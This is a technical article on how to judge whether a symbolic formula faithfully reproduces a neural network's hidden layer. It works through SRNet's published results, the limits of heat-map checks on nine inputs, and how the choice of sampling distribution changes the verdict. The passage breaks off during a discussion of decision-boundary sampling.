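# Checking a Symbolic Surrogate Against a Neural Network's Hidden Layer

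## What is compared, and the claims a match could support

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps are set by training on examples, not by a programmer. Even a small network has hundreds or thousands of them, and a person can learn very little about what the network computes from reading them. One response is to look for a short formula, called a symbolic surrogate, that gives nearly the same numbers as some part of the network, and to study the formula instead. Anyone who proposes a surrogate has to show that it can stand in for that part, usually by giving both the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

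### Layers, units and activations

The part in question is a hidden layer. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the standard design. A network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each unit's state is a single number called its activation. The activations of the input layer represent the facts of the case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and those of the output layer represent the network's answer. Any layer between the two is hidden. In the simplest networks, activations pass only from input to output.

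A hidden unit does two things with the activations that reach it. It multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and adds a constant, the bias:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + θᵢ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the previous layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to i, and θᵢ is the bias of unit i. The unit then passes this sum through a fixed curve. A classic choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Many newer networks use other curves after the same weighted sum.

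The running example is the smallest possible hidden layer, one unit with one input, which computes s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The proposed surrogate is the line g(x) = 0.5 + 0.25x, which is tangent to s at x = 0.

| x | unit s(x) | surrogate g(x) | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.500 | 0.518 |

Most people would call the match good at x = 1, but at x = 4 the line gives 1.500, which no logistic unit can output.

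### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a formula of fixed shape, such as a straight line, and tunes its constants. Symbolic regression also searches over possible shapes. The program stores each candidate formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The line above, 0.25x + 0.5, is a tree of five nodes: a plus sign at the top, 0.5 on one branch, and on the other a multiplication sign that joins 0.25 and x. A formula's length is measured by its number of nodes.

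There are far too many trees to try them all, so PySR, a symbolic regression program by Miles Cranmer, evolves them. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes the steps. The program starts with several separate populations of formulas. It draws a few formulas at random from one population, usually two, and ranks them by a fitness score that combines accuracy and shortness. The fittest usually wins, but sometimes the next fittest wins by chance. The program copies the winner and alters the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by swapping branches with another formula. It then keeps or rejects the altered copy based on its fitness, again with some chance involved. After a round of these contests, the program may simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and retune their constants, and it occasionally moves formulas between populations.

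A longer formula can usually buy a closer fit, so the program does not return a single winner. It keeps the best formula it has found at each length, a list known as the Pareto front, and somebody then has to choose from the list. PySR's own rule gives each formula a score for how much error it removes per added node, compared with the next shorter formula on the front:

score = −log(error of this formula / error of the shorter one) / (nodes added)

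Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the front goes directly from the constant 0.5, which has one node, to the line, which has five. The constant's average error against the sigmoid is 0.120 and the line's is 0.0049, which gives the line a score of about 0.80. A front for this unit would probably include something better, though. If the user allows exponentials and reciprocals, the search can use 1/(1 + 1/e^x), which is the sigmoid and takes six nodes (eight under SymTorch's default settings, which count an exponential as three). Its error is zero apart from rounding, so it would easily score higher than the line. The example uses the line because a real layer, with many units and inputs, seldom has a short exact formula, and the search then returns one that fits well in some places and poorly in others.

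To fit a formula to a layer, the user runs the trained network on sample data and records the layer's inputs and outputs. For the sigmoid unit, these would be pairs such as (1, 0.731) and (4, 0.982). The search uses the recorded inputs as its variables and the recorded outputs as its targets. It does not use the answers the network was trained on. If a layer has several outputs, Tan and colleagues fit a separate formula to each. The user then picks formulas from the fronts and compares their outputs with the layer's.

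The number of possible formulas grows combinatorially with the number of input variables, and Tan and colleagues say the search for a formula becomes steadily less tractable as the layer gets wider. For a wide layer, researchers have to compress the inputs first, and the formula then describes the compressed inputs.

### Rules first, then formulas

The idea of replacing a network with something readable is older than these tools. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the methods that had accumulated by then and proposed criteria for judging them. In Zhou's summary of their scheme, "decompositional" methods extract rules from each unit and then combine them, "pedagogical"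 methods treat the whole network as opaque and look for rules that lead straight from its inputs to its outputs, and "eclectic" methods mix the two. The criteria were fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules extracted after separate training sessions classify the test cases alike) and comprehensibility, which people measured by counting the rules and their conditions. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built a well-known pedagogical method called Trepan, which queries a trained network as a black box and grows a decision tree from its outputs. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same classification.

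Formulas for parts of networks came to prominence in 2020, when Miles Cranmer and colleagues fitted them to a component of graph networks, which represent objects such as planets as points and the interactions between them as links. The component they chose handles the links. Tan and colleagues, a group that includes Cranmer, report that the formulas recovered known force laws and that the same approach led to a new formula for the density of dark matter halos. *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SRNet, which looks for a formula for every layer of an ordinary network at once. SymTorch followed in 2026 as a general package for PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks. The SymTorch paper describes it as the only open-source framework that finds formulas layer by layer, and reports trying it on models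 of physical systems and on layers of a language model. In the terms of the 1990s, these methods are hybrids because they open the network to reach one component, then treat that component as a black box, giving the search only its recorded inputs and outputs.

### The network, the data and the law

"The formula fits" can mean that it fits the network, that it fits the data on which the network trained, or that it fits the law in the world that produced those data. Fidelity is the first of these only. Zhou gives the distinction in symbols. Let f_R be the function that the extracted rules compute, f_N the function that the network computes, and h the function that everybody wanted in the first place. Then, over a test set of inputs x,

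fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

These definitions suit rules that sort cases into classes. A formula that returns decimals will almost never equal the network's value exactly, so formulas need a measure of distance in place of "≠", but the distinction stays the same.

Zhou's main point is that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. On a test case that the network gets wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they copy its answer and lose fidelity if they give the right one. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. The conflict already shows in Craven and Shavlik's results. On a set of heart-disease records, their tree agreed with the network it came from on 94.1% of test examples and was correct on 81.8%, while the network was correct on 84.5%. On a set of DNA sequences called promoters, the tree was correct more often (87.6%) than it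 agreed with the network (85.7%).

Whether that is good news depends on what the tree is for. It should be judged by accuracy alone if the network was trained only as a means to a readable predictor, and by fidelity alone if the goal is to understand the network. Zhou argues that rules that outperform the network are undesirable for the second goal, because they cannot show how the network works. A symbolic surrogate for a hidden layer is meant to describe the network, so Zhou's argument applies to it in full.

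The same thing happens with formulas. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one simulated path of the Lorenz system, a small set of equations whose solutions are chaotic, and then replaced the central part of the network with formulas. The original network predicted best on the training path, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error on 200 other paths from random starting points. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to its single path. The lower error is useful for predicting the Lorenz system, but it is also a sign that the formulas compute something different from what the network computes on those 200 paths.

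Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the arithmetic of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For addition, multiplication and Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, the textbook formula was on the Pareto front, but PySR's scoring rule ranked a messier formula with extra terms higher. They read the extra terms as systematic errors by the model. If they are right, the messier formula has higher fidelity to the model, while the textbook formula describes only the correct arithmetic. The extra terms could also be accidents of the problems sampled, and telling which requires testing the formulas on new problems.

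A network can match its data well and still miss the law behind them. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues of transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on the motion of planets. The predictions were accurate, but formulas fitted to them gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravitation. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to such a network should also be wrong about gravity, because it is meant to reproduce what the network computes.

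There are fewer possible targets to check against for a hidden layer than for a whole network. Training examples specify what the output units should produce, but not the hidden ones. Craven describes hidden units as "derived features" that need not correspond to anything an expert would recognise, since one meaningful feature may be spread over many units and one unit may contribute to many features. So there is normally no recorded or theoretical value for a hidden activation, and the network's own value is the only standard. The link component in a graph network is an exception, because the design pushes it to compute the force between two objects, and physical theory can supply a value for that force. Tan and colleagues stress that without constraints of this kind, a network may split a single function into tangled fragments across several components.

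### Five claims that a match might support

Suppose, then, that fidelity is the right standard and that the numbers from the layer and the formula look close. People draw quite different conclusions from this. At least five are worth keeping apart:

1. The formula agrees with the layer, within some stated tolerance, on the inputs that somebody tried.
2. The formula is close to the layer on average, over a stated distribution of inputs.
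3. The formula is close to the layer everywhere in a stated region of inputs.
4. With the formula in the layer's place, the rest of the network gives the same final output, or nearly the same.
5. The formula works by the same mechanism as the layer, meaning the same intermediate steps, each depending on the others in the same way.

The sigmoid example shows how much these claims differ. At x = −1, 0 and 1, the gap between the unit and the line is 0.019, 0 and 0.019. With a tolerance of 0.02, the two agree on the tried inputs, but that claim covers only those three inputs. A claim about the average gap also covers untried inputs, and it requires a specified distribution of inputs. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average gap is 0.0049. If instead 99 inputs in every 100 are exactly 0 and the other is 4, the average gap is almost the same, 0.0052, but the gap at 4 is 0.518.

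Closeness everywhere in a region rules out such surprises, provided the region is the right one. The gap between the line and the sigmoid grows with distance from zero, so it is largest at the ends of an interval, reaching 0.019 between −1 and 1 and 0.518 between −4 and 4. A bound that holds throughout a region also bounds the average gap for any distribution inside it and the gap on any sample from it. A small average gap, or a small gap on a sample, does not guarantee a small gap throughout the region.

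How closely a formula matches the layer is a separate question from how much it affects the rest of the network, which depends on what the next layer does with the activation. If a unit in the next layer gives s(x) a weight of 10, the small gap at x = 1 shifts that unit's sum by about 0.19. If every unit in the next layer gives it a weight of zero, even the large gap at x = 4 changes nothing.

Mechanism is even harder to infer from outputs. The expression 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(x/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, equals s(x) for every x. It would therefore pass any comparison of outputs, including one at the network's final output, but no such comparison could show whether the unit computes its value this way or with the original formula. Conversely, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−1.1x)) follows the unit's own steps with one constant slightly off, and at x = 1 it gives 0.750, the same value to three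 decimals as the straight line.

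## The heat-map check on nine random inputs

The usual form of this check goes back to a paper that Luo and colleagues presented in July 2022 at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. The paper describes SRNet, their layer-by-layer search for formulas. To show how well the formulas fitted, they fed nine random inputs to each network and to its formulas, and drew the two sets of numbers side by side as heat maps.

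Tan and colleagues later ran the network with the formula in the layer's place. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Refining Neural Network with Symbolic Regression*, and also retrain the rest of the network around the formula. Two of them are also authors on the SRNet paper. The older check is still worth examining in detail because the SRNet paper contains enough numbers to test the check itself. One of its examples, a network trained on 2 sin(x)cos(y), shows several things that can go wrong.

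### One formula for each layer

SRNet gives each layer a single formula, however many units the layer has. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the surrogate for layer i is

hᵢˢ = wᵢ fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁ˢ) + bᵢ

Here hᵢ₋₁ˢ is the list of numbers that the previous layer's surrogate outputs. The search has to find fᵢ, a formula that turns this list into one number. The weights wᵢ and constants bᵢ are lists with one entry per unit. If the layer has three units and fᵢ comes to 2, the surrogate values for units 1, 2 and 3 are 2w₁ + b₁, 2w₂ + b₂ and 2w₃ + b₃. The first layer's formula takes the network's inputs instead of a surrogate's output.

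Luo and colleagues chose a single formula because they wanted a general description of the whole layer. They built SRNet on Cartesian genetic programming, a form of symbolic regression that can return several outputs at once, but each output would have described one unit.

Cartesian genetic programming stores a formula as a grid of cells (ten by ten in these experiments). Each cell holds an operation, such as addition or a sine, and the indices of the earlier cells that supply its inputs, so changing one entry changes the formula. A full candidate has one grid per layer. For each grid, the program computes the w and b that bring the surrogate closest to the network's activations. It then builds a parent one layer at a time. It takes the first-layer formula with the smallest error, feeds its output to each candidate's second-layer formula, takes the best of those, and continues to the last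 layer. It makes altered copies of this parent and repeats the process for up to 5,000 generations.

The program picks the first formula based only on its error on the first layer. If that formula leaves out an input variable, no later formula can restore that variable.

The score for a full candidate, which Luo and colleagues call its fitness, adds up the errors of all the layers:

fitness = (1/N) Σᵢ MSE(hᵢ, hᵢˢ) + E(y, yˢ)

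N is the number of hidden layers, and y and yˢ are the final outputs of the network and the surrogate. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the network's values and the surrogate's. The output error E is also a mean squared error if the network predicts a number. If the network sorts cases into classes, E is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty on wrong probabilities. A lower score is better, and a perfect surrogate would score 0.

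### Twelve small networks and their errors

Luo and colleagues tried SRNet on 12 regression problems, six from a common set of symbolic regression benchmarks and six from physics. For each problem, they sampled data from the known formula and kept 20% for testing. They used the rest to train a small network with two or three hidden layers of three to five sigmoid units each, and ran the search 30 times on each network. They also tried SRNet on five classification datasets, using networks with much wider layers of 100 or 200 units. For these, they fitted the formulas to points near the network's decision boundaries.

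For six of the regression problems, they print the formulas and errors layer by layer. These are the errors, rounded to three figures:

| Problem | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K0: sin(x) + sin(x + x²) | 0.000674 | 0.0000754 | – | 0.000237 |
| K1: 2 sin(x)cos(y) | 0.0534 | 0.00139 | – | 0.0688 |
| K2: 3 + 2.13 ln\|x\| | 0.0326 | 0.0104 | – | 0.200 |
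| K3: a sum of two fractions in x and y | 0.0386 | 0.00364 | 0.000287 | 0.0132 |
| F0: relativistic mass | 0.00635 | 0.0104 | – | 0.0963 |
| F1: force between two charges | 0.00959 | 0.000246 | – | 0.00145 |

All the hidden-layer errors are below 0.1, which Luo and colleagues take to mean that the formulas represent the layers. These are squared errors, so their square roots give a better idea of the typical gap. For K1, the square root is 0.23 in the first hidden layer and 0.037 in the second, on units whose values lie between 0 and 1.

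Luo and colleagues also combine the layer formulas into one long formula for each network and print a number under it, 0.0962 for K1. This number is the fitness of the whole candidate, though a reader could easily mistake it for the error of the combined formula. The two hidden-layer errors average 0.0274, and adding the output error of 0.0688 gives 0.0962. The same calculation reproduces the printed number, within rounding, for all six problems. The combined formula's error against the network's final output is therefore in the last column, 0.0688 for K1.

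### Nine inputs side by side

The table gives averages, while the heat maps show individual inputs. For a given layer, Luo and colleagues put nine random values into both the network and the formula, and drew a small map for each. Each map compares the activations of the network's units with the formula's values, using colour to show the size of each number. They use the maps to explain the table. The colours agree better for the second hidden layer of K0 than for that of K1, which fits with the errors of 0.0000754 for K0 and 0.00139 for K1.

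Luo and colleagues do not say how they drew the nine values, either in their account of the figure or on the project page where they offer the code for the experiments. They may have used the range of the training data or a wider one. The omission matters more if someone treats the match on nine inputs as evidence about the layer in general than if the figure is only an illustration. Nine inputs are very few for a general claim, however they were drawn.

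### An error 43 times the average

Luo and colleagues report the numbers for one of the maps. In the second hidden layer of K1, for the first of the nine inputs, the network's three units give [0.6, 0.6, 0.3] and the formula gives [0.9, 0.9, 0.3]. The rest of this section uses figures like these from the SRNet paper in calculations that Luo and colleagues did not make.

The gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the mean squared error for the first input is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. The average in the table for the same layer is 0.00139, so this input's error is about 43 times the average.

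The average error limits how many inputs can be much worse than the rest. A squared error cannot be negative, so if more than 2.3% of inputs had an error of 0.06 or more, those inputs alone would push the average above 0.00139. The 2.3% bound comes from Markov's inequality and is 0.00139/0.06. If the average covers all 200 samples in the K1 dataset, at most four could have an error this large. If Luo and colleagues drew the nine inputs independently from the distribution on which they fitted the formula, the chance that at least one had an error this large is at most 1 − (1 − 0.023)⁹, or about 19%.

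Rounding weakens this somewhat, because the readings have one decimal and a gap of 0.3 could be as small as 0.2. The error would then be 0.027, which is still 19 times the average, and the chance of seeing one such input among nine could be as high as 38%. The map and the table fit together poorly, but they don't contradict each other.

There are several possible explanations:

- One of the nine inputs happened to be among the rare bad ones.
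- The nine inputs came from a wider range than the data used for fitting, so the average in the table does not apply to them.
- The table and the figure come from different runs of the search. There were 30 runs for each network, and each could end with a different formula.
- The formula received different things in the two cases, for example the previous surrogate's output for the table and the network's own activations for the figure.
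- One of the numbers is a slip. The paper has at least one other inconsistency about K1: the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, is 0.01 in the text and 0.1 in the table of networks.

The published figures do not settle which of these is right. Someone with the code and the trained network probably could.

### A surrogate on a straight line

Even if the search ran forever and found the best possible formula for each layer, there would still be an error in most cases because of the form w f + b.

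The layer's activations for one input are a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a layer of three units has an ordinary three-dimensional space. Many inputs give a cloud of points. The surrogate's outputs are points in the same space, but they all have the form b + w·t, where t is the single number that f returns. They therefore lie on the straight line through b in the direction w, and a better f can only change where on that line they fall.

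The best that f can do is to pick, for each input, the point on the line nearest to the network's activations. The best line is the one that makes these distances smallest on average, and it runs through the centre of the cloud along its first principal component, the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. All the spread in the other directions remains as error. If λ₁ is the variance along the first principal component, λ₂ the variance along the second and so on, a layer with n units has

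lowest possible error = (λ₂ + λ₃ + … + λₙ) / n

For example, suppose a layer has two sigmoid units that compute s(x) and s(y), with x and y independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each unit has a variance of 0.0189, and because the units vary independently, a line can capture only half of their total variance. The lowest possible error for a surrogate of SRNet's form is therefore 0.0095, half the error of 0.0189 from replacing both units with the constant 0.5. A separate formula for each unit could reproduce the layer exactly.

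By the same inequality, if the error in the second hidden layer of K1 really is 0.00139, the variance outside the first principal component is at most 0.00139 per unit. So on the inputs used for fitting, those three units rise and fall almost together, and a single formula is a sensible description of them. The first hidden layer's error of 0.0534 could be because its units do not move together, or because the search found a poor formula. Luo and colleagues do not report the layer's variance, so nobody can tell from the table how much of the error was avoidable.

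The limit carries over from one layer to the next. In the K1 surrogate, the second formula subtracts the first unit of the first surrogate layer from the third. Both units are straight-line functions of the same t, so their difference is too. The output formula does a similar subtraction. The two later formulas therefore only rescale and shift what the first one computed, so all of the three-layer surrogate's dependence on the inputs comes from its first layer.

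Luo and colleagues noticed that the output layer can be hard to fit, with errors above 1 on two of the 12 problems. They attribute this to the network giving each unit of its last hidden layer its own weight, while the surrogate has a single weight on a single formula. That difference is real, but separate weights would not help here, because the units of the surrogate's last hidden layer all carry the same t, and any weighted sum of them is still a straight-line function of t.

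The straight line also undermines what one might read into the names of the units. In the "adult" dataset, the task is to predict from records about people whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units, and SRNet's formula for the second consists of one term, unit 85 of the first surrogate layer. It looks as if the program had located the one unit that matters. But surrogate unit 85 is w₈₅t + b₈₅, and any other unit k is wₖt + bₖ. As long as wₖ is not zero,

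unit 85 = (w₈₅/wₖ) · unit k + a constant

The next layer has its own w and b, which can absorb the factor and the constant. A formula naming unit 12 or unit 60 instead of unit 85 would therefore give exactly the same outputs, provided that unit's weight is not zero. The search happened to pick 85, and this is not evidence that unit 85 of the network is special.

Newer methods loosen the limit but don't always remove it. Tan and colleagues fit a separate formula to each output of a layer, so they are not confined to a line. In the layers of a language model, however, they first reduce the numbers to a few principal components, which discards information that even a perfect formula could not recover. At most of the settings they tried, the reduction alone harmed the model's predictions of text about as much as the reduction and the formulas together.

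### The missing cosine

The network for K1 learned from samples of 2 sin(x)cos(y), with x and y between −1 and 1. The combined formula that SRNet extracted from it is

1.69 sin(x) − 0.01y + 0.0021

The cosine has disappeared, and the only remaining term in y can shift the output by at most 0.01 on this range. That term also has the wrong shape, because it changes sign with y, unlike the cosine.

Leaving out y adds surprisingly little error on average, so a formula can have a very good average score without it. The best approximation that uses only x replaces cos(y) with its average on the interval, 0.841. This gives 1.683 sin(x), which is almost the formula that SRNet found. With inputs spread evenly over the range, 1.683 sin(x) explains 97% of the target's variance, with a mean squared error of 0.021 out of a total variance of 0.793. The error is small because sin(x) runs from −0.84 to 0.84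 on this range, whereas cos(y) only moves between 0.54 and 1.

At individual points the loss is easier to see. With x fixed at 1:

| y | target 2 sin(1)cos(y) | extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.683 | 1.424 |
| 0.5 | 1.477 | 1.419 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 1.414 |

If the network fails on some input, Luo and colleagues suggest comparing its answer with this formula's to study the gap between the network and "the real model". But at x = 1 and y = 1, the correct answer is 0.909 and the formula is off by 0.5, so the comparison would make a correct network look wrong.

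They also claim that SRNet's formulas tend towards the true data outside the training range, which they tested on domains five times as large. This is doubtful for K1. If both variables run from −5 to 5, cos(y) is often negative, and the extracted formula then usually has the wrong sign. Its mean squared error against the target is about 3.2, while a formula that always returned 0 would have an error of 1.0.

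All these comparisons are with the target, 2 sin(x)cos(y), but a surrogate is supposed to match the network. Luo and colleagues do not report how much the network's output depends on y, so it is unclear whether the search missed a cosine the network had learned or the formula correctly omits one it never learned.

The reported error only slightly narrows down how strongly the network depends on y. If the network had learned the target perfectly, the formula's error against it should be about 0.021, but the table gives 0.0688. So the network probably differs from the target in some way that the formula does not reproduce. Because the formula hardly changes with y, any variation that y causes in the network's output adds to that error. The mean square of that variation can therefore be at most about 0.07, compared with 0.021 in the target. The network could depend on y more strongly than the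 target does, or not at all. One could test this by holding x fixed, varying y and recording the network's output. Nine random inputs are poorly suited to this because it is unlikely that any two of them have nearly the same x and clearly different y.

The same doubt applies to the adult dataset. Luo and colleagues conclude from the extracted formula that the classification depends only on relationship, race and capital gain. Those are the only features in the formula, just as x is nearly the only variable in the K1 formula, but it would take the same kind of test to find out whether the network uses the other features.

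### Which units fail, and where

A heat map shows which units are wrong, which the average of 0.00139 for the second hidden layer of K1 cannot show. On the first input, the formula is too high by 0.3 on each of the first two units and agrees with the network to one decimal on the third. If one unit is off by a similar amount on all nine inputs, its constant in b is probably wrong. If most units are wrong on one input and fine on the other eight, it makes sense to look at what is unusual about that input and try more like it.

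The maps can also show the straight line in SRNet's surrogates. The formula's units must all change in the same fixed proportions from one input to the next. The network's units may change in other proportions. For instance, two of them might rise together on one pair of inputs and move in opposite directions on another. In that case, a longer search for f will not remove the mismatch, and the layer needs more than one formula.

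## Choosing the inputs, and what the formula is fed

The straight line 0.5 + 0.25x can pass or fail a comparison with the sigmoid unit depending only on the range of x. The table shows the mean squared error and R² (the share of the variance in the unit's output that the line accounts for) for inputs spread evenly over two ranges.

| Range of x | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000053 | 0.997 |
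| −4 to 4 | 0.054 | 0.58 |

For the same unit and formula, the error is about 1,000 times larger on the wide range than on the narrow one. A flatter line, 0.5 + 0.153x, fits the wide range far better, with an R² of 0.97, but its error on the narrow range is about 45 times that of the original line. Which line describes the unit better depends on which inputs matter.

Whether the formula's failure on the wide range matters depends on the claim. If the network only sends this unit values between −1 and 1 in use, the failure is irrelevant to claims about how the network behaves there. But the success on the narrow range is weak evidence for a claim that also covers unusual inputs.

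### Uniform draws from a box

The simplest method is to draw each input independently and uniformly between a set minimum and maximum. The possible points fill a rectangle when there are two inputs and a higher-dimensional box when there are more. Luo and colleagues used such ranges for their regression problems. For relativistic mass, they drew the rest mass between 1 and 5, the velocity between 1 and 2, and the speed of light between 3 and 10.

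Drawing inputs from a box needs no dataset, can supply any number of points, and covers rare inputs as thoroughly as common ones. It suits problems whose variables can vary independently, as they can in many physical formulas.

Drawing each input independently suits a hidden layer much less well. The units of the previous layer all respond to the same network inputs, so their activations are related, and independent draws ignore this. Suppose the previous layer has two units, h₁ = s(x) and h₂ = s(−x). These always add up to 1, so every pair the network can produce lies on one diagonal of the unit square, and a point drawn at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it.

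Suppose a unit in the next layer computes s(4h₁ − 4h₂), and the proposed surrogate is s(8h₁ − 4). Because h₂ = 1 − h₁, the two are equal for every input to the network. But at the random point (0.9, 0.9), the unit gives 0.5 and the surrogate gives 0.961. A check with uniform draws would therefore reject a formula that is exactly right for every input to the network. It could also accept a bad formula, because one that is wrong only in a thin strip around the line h₂ = 1 − h₁ would score well on uniform draws but be wrong every time the network ran.

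The relation between units in a trained network is seldom exact but can be strong. For example, the three units in the second hidden layer of K1 seem to move almost together, so three independent random numbers would nearly always be a combination that those units never pass to the output layer.

### Recording what reaches the layer

To get realistic combinations, one can run the network on suitable inputs and record the values that arrive at the layer. The distribution of these values, called the layer-input distribution, depends on the network's inputs. For the first hidden layer, it is the distribution of the data. Luo and colleagues recorded the layer-input distribution for data drawn from a box, while Tan and colleagues recorded it for ordinary text when they fitted formulas to a language model.

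The check should use different inputs from the search, because a search through many formulas can find one that fits chance features of its sample. With the language model, Tan and colleagues used three sets of text, each of about 178,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted the formulas on the first, chose which layers to replace on the second, and measured the effect on the third. The third set gives a fairer test than the second, because choosing the layers that do best on one set makes the results on that set look too good.

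Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, make the layer-input distribution part of the definition of a match. In the networks they study, each connection carries a learned curve φ of one variable where an ordinary network has a weight. They count a curve as expressible if some short formula s satisfies

root mean squared gap between φ and s ≤ ε × standard deviation of φ

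They compute both sides of the condition over the values that reach that connection when the network runs on a stated distribution of inputs. The condition is equivalent to R² ≥ 1 − ε², so with ε = 0.1, one of the two tolerances they use, a formula needs an R² of at least 0.99. The line 0.5 + 0.25x would meet this standard as an approximation of the sigmoid if the unit received values spread evenly between −1 and 1, but not if they were spread evenly between −4 and 4.

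One of their networks predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, and shows why a formula should be reported with its input range. For one recipe, the part of the network that contributes most to the predicted growth in strength contains a linear term and two trigonometric terms in the logarithm of age. Its contribution rises ever more slowly between day 3 and day 365, as is normal for curing concrete, even though the trigonometric terms suggest a wave. Bagrow and Bongard warn that these terms do not guarantee a steady rise at other ages.

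Recorded values are mostly common cases, so they can miss rare ones. If one network input in 10,000 sends the sigmoid unit a value of 4, a few hundred recorded inputs will probably not include such an input. A claim about every input would also require a deliberate search for bad cases.

### Gaussian draws in activation space

A compromise is to record the activations and draw new points from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances. Covariances measure how pairs of units vary together, so the draws keep any linear relation between units. In the example with h₁ + h₂ = 1, every draw would also add up to 1. Some draws, such as (1.1, −0.1), would still be impossible because a sigmoid unit's output always lies between 0 and 1. The draws also lose any curved relations between units.

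Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, argue for accepting this. They want to learn about the network while assuming as little as possible about the data. Of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least additional structure. They argue that using a Gaussian keeps an approximation from overfitting to one training set.

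The assumption also allows them to calculate the best approximation directly from the weights of a network with one hidden layer. The best line through any curve f has the slope Cov[x, f(x)] / Var[x], which one would normally estimate from samples. For Gaussian x, a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov[x, f(x)] = Var[x] · E[f′(x)]

so the slope of the best line is the average slope of the curve. For the sigmoid unit with inputs centred on 0, that is 0.207 if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.151 if it is 2. The slope of 0.25 in the running example is the limit as the spread shrinks to nothing. The best line therefore depends on the width of the Gaussian, just as it depended on the width of the range.

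To get a quadratic approximation, Belrose and Rigg treat the squares and products of the inputs as extra variables and solve the same kind of problem. They tested this on a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For the input distribution, they used a mixture of Gaussians that matched the mean and covariance of each digit's images. The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

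They chose MNIST partly because it is a favourable case. People find it hard to tell real digits from samples of such a mixture. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. An image of 784 pixels has more than 300,000 squares and products of pixel values, too many for the exact solution, so they started from the solution for a simpler Gaussian and refined it on samples from the mixture. Where the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive, they recommend refining the solution in a similar way on samples from the distribution of interest.

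### Points around one case

A check can also be confined to the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME, a widely used method, explains one prediction of a network by making random variations of the input and fitting a linear model to the network's answers. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, fits a symbolic formula and adds real data. It takes the J real data points nearest to the chosen input x*, draws further synthetic points from a Gaussian around x*, and looks for the formula s that minimises

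Σ π(z)[f(z) − s(z)]² over the synthetic points + M · Σ [f(z) − s(z)]² over the real neighbours

Here f is the network, and the weight π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) falls from 1 towards 0 as z moves away from x*. The constant M sets how much the real neighbours count. The real points help the formula fit inputs that actually occur, and the synthetic points fill the gaps between them.

*SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, part of the documentation for Tan and colleagues' SymTorch package, includes a worked example that shows how much depends on the settings. A network has learned to separate two interleaved spirals, and the example fits a formula to 50 real neighbours and 10,000 synthetic points. With M at its default of 1, the real points have very little influence, and they might need an M of up to 200 to count as much as the synthetic ones. The width of the region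 is not entirely clear. According to the text, the synthetic points have half the variance of the neighbours, but the code that draws them for the plots halves the standard deviation, which gives a quarter of the variance.

The example's results also show how one-sided a neighbourhood can be. The network outputs 0 or 1, and the best constant formula in the results is 0.9994. The constant that minimises squared error is the weighted average of the outputs, so only about 0.06% of the weight was on points where the network outputs 0. The formula that the program selected fits every point, but the program had very few points for locating where the network's output changes.

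Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight datasets, at five inputs in each, and checked the surrogates on new points from the same neighbourhoods. SLIME consistently matched the network more closely. This is good evidence about those 40 neighbourhoods, but not about the regions between them.

### Points near a decision boundary

For a network that sorts cases into classes, the places where its answer changes may matter more than any one neighbourhood. Luo and colleagues sampled these places for their five classification datasets. Their reason was that a network's outputs on its training data are too sparse to show fully how it divides up the space of inputs. Their procedure draws random points within the range of the training data, runs them through the network, and keeps the points with the smallest value of

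d = Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

where C is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. They kept 1,000 points for each dataset.

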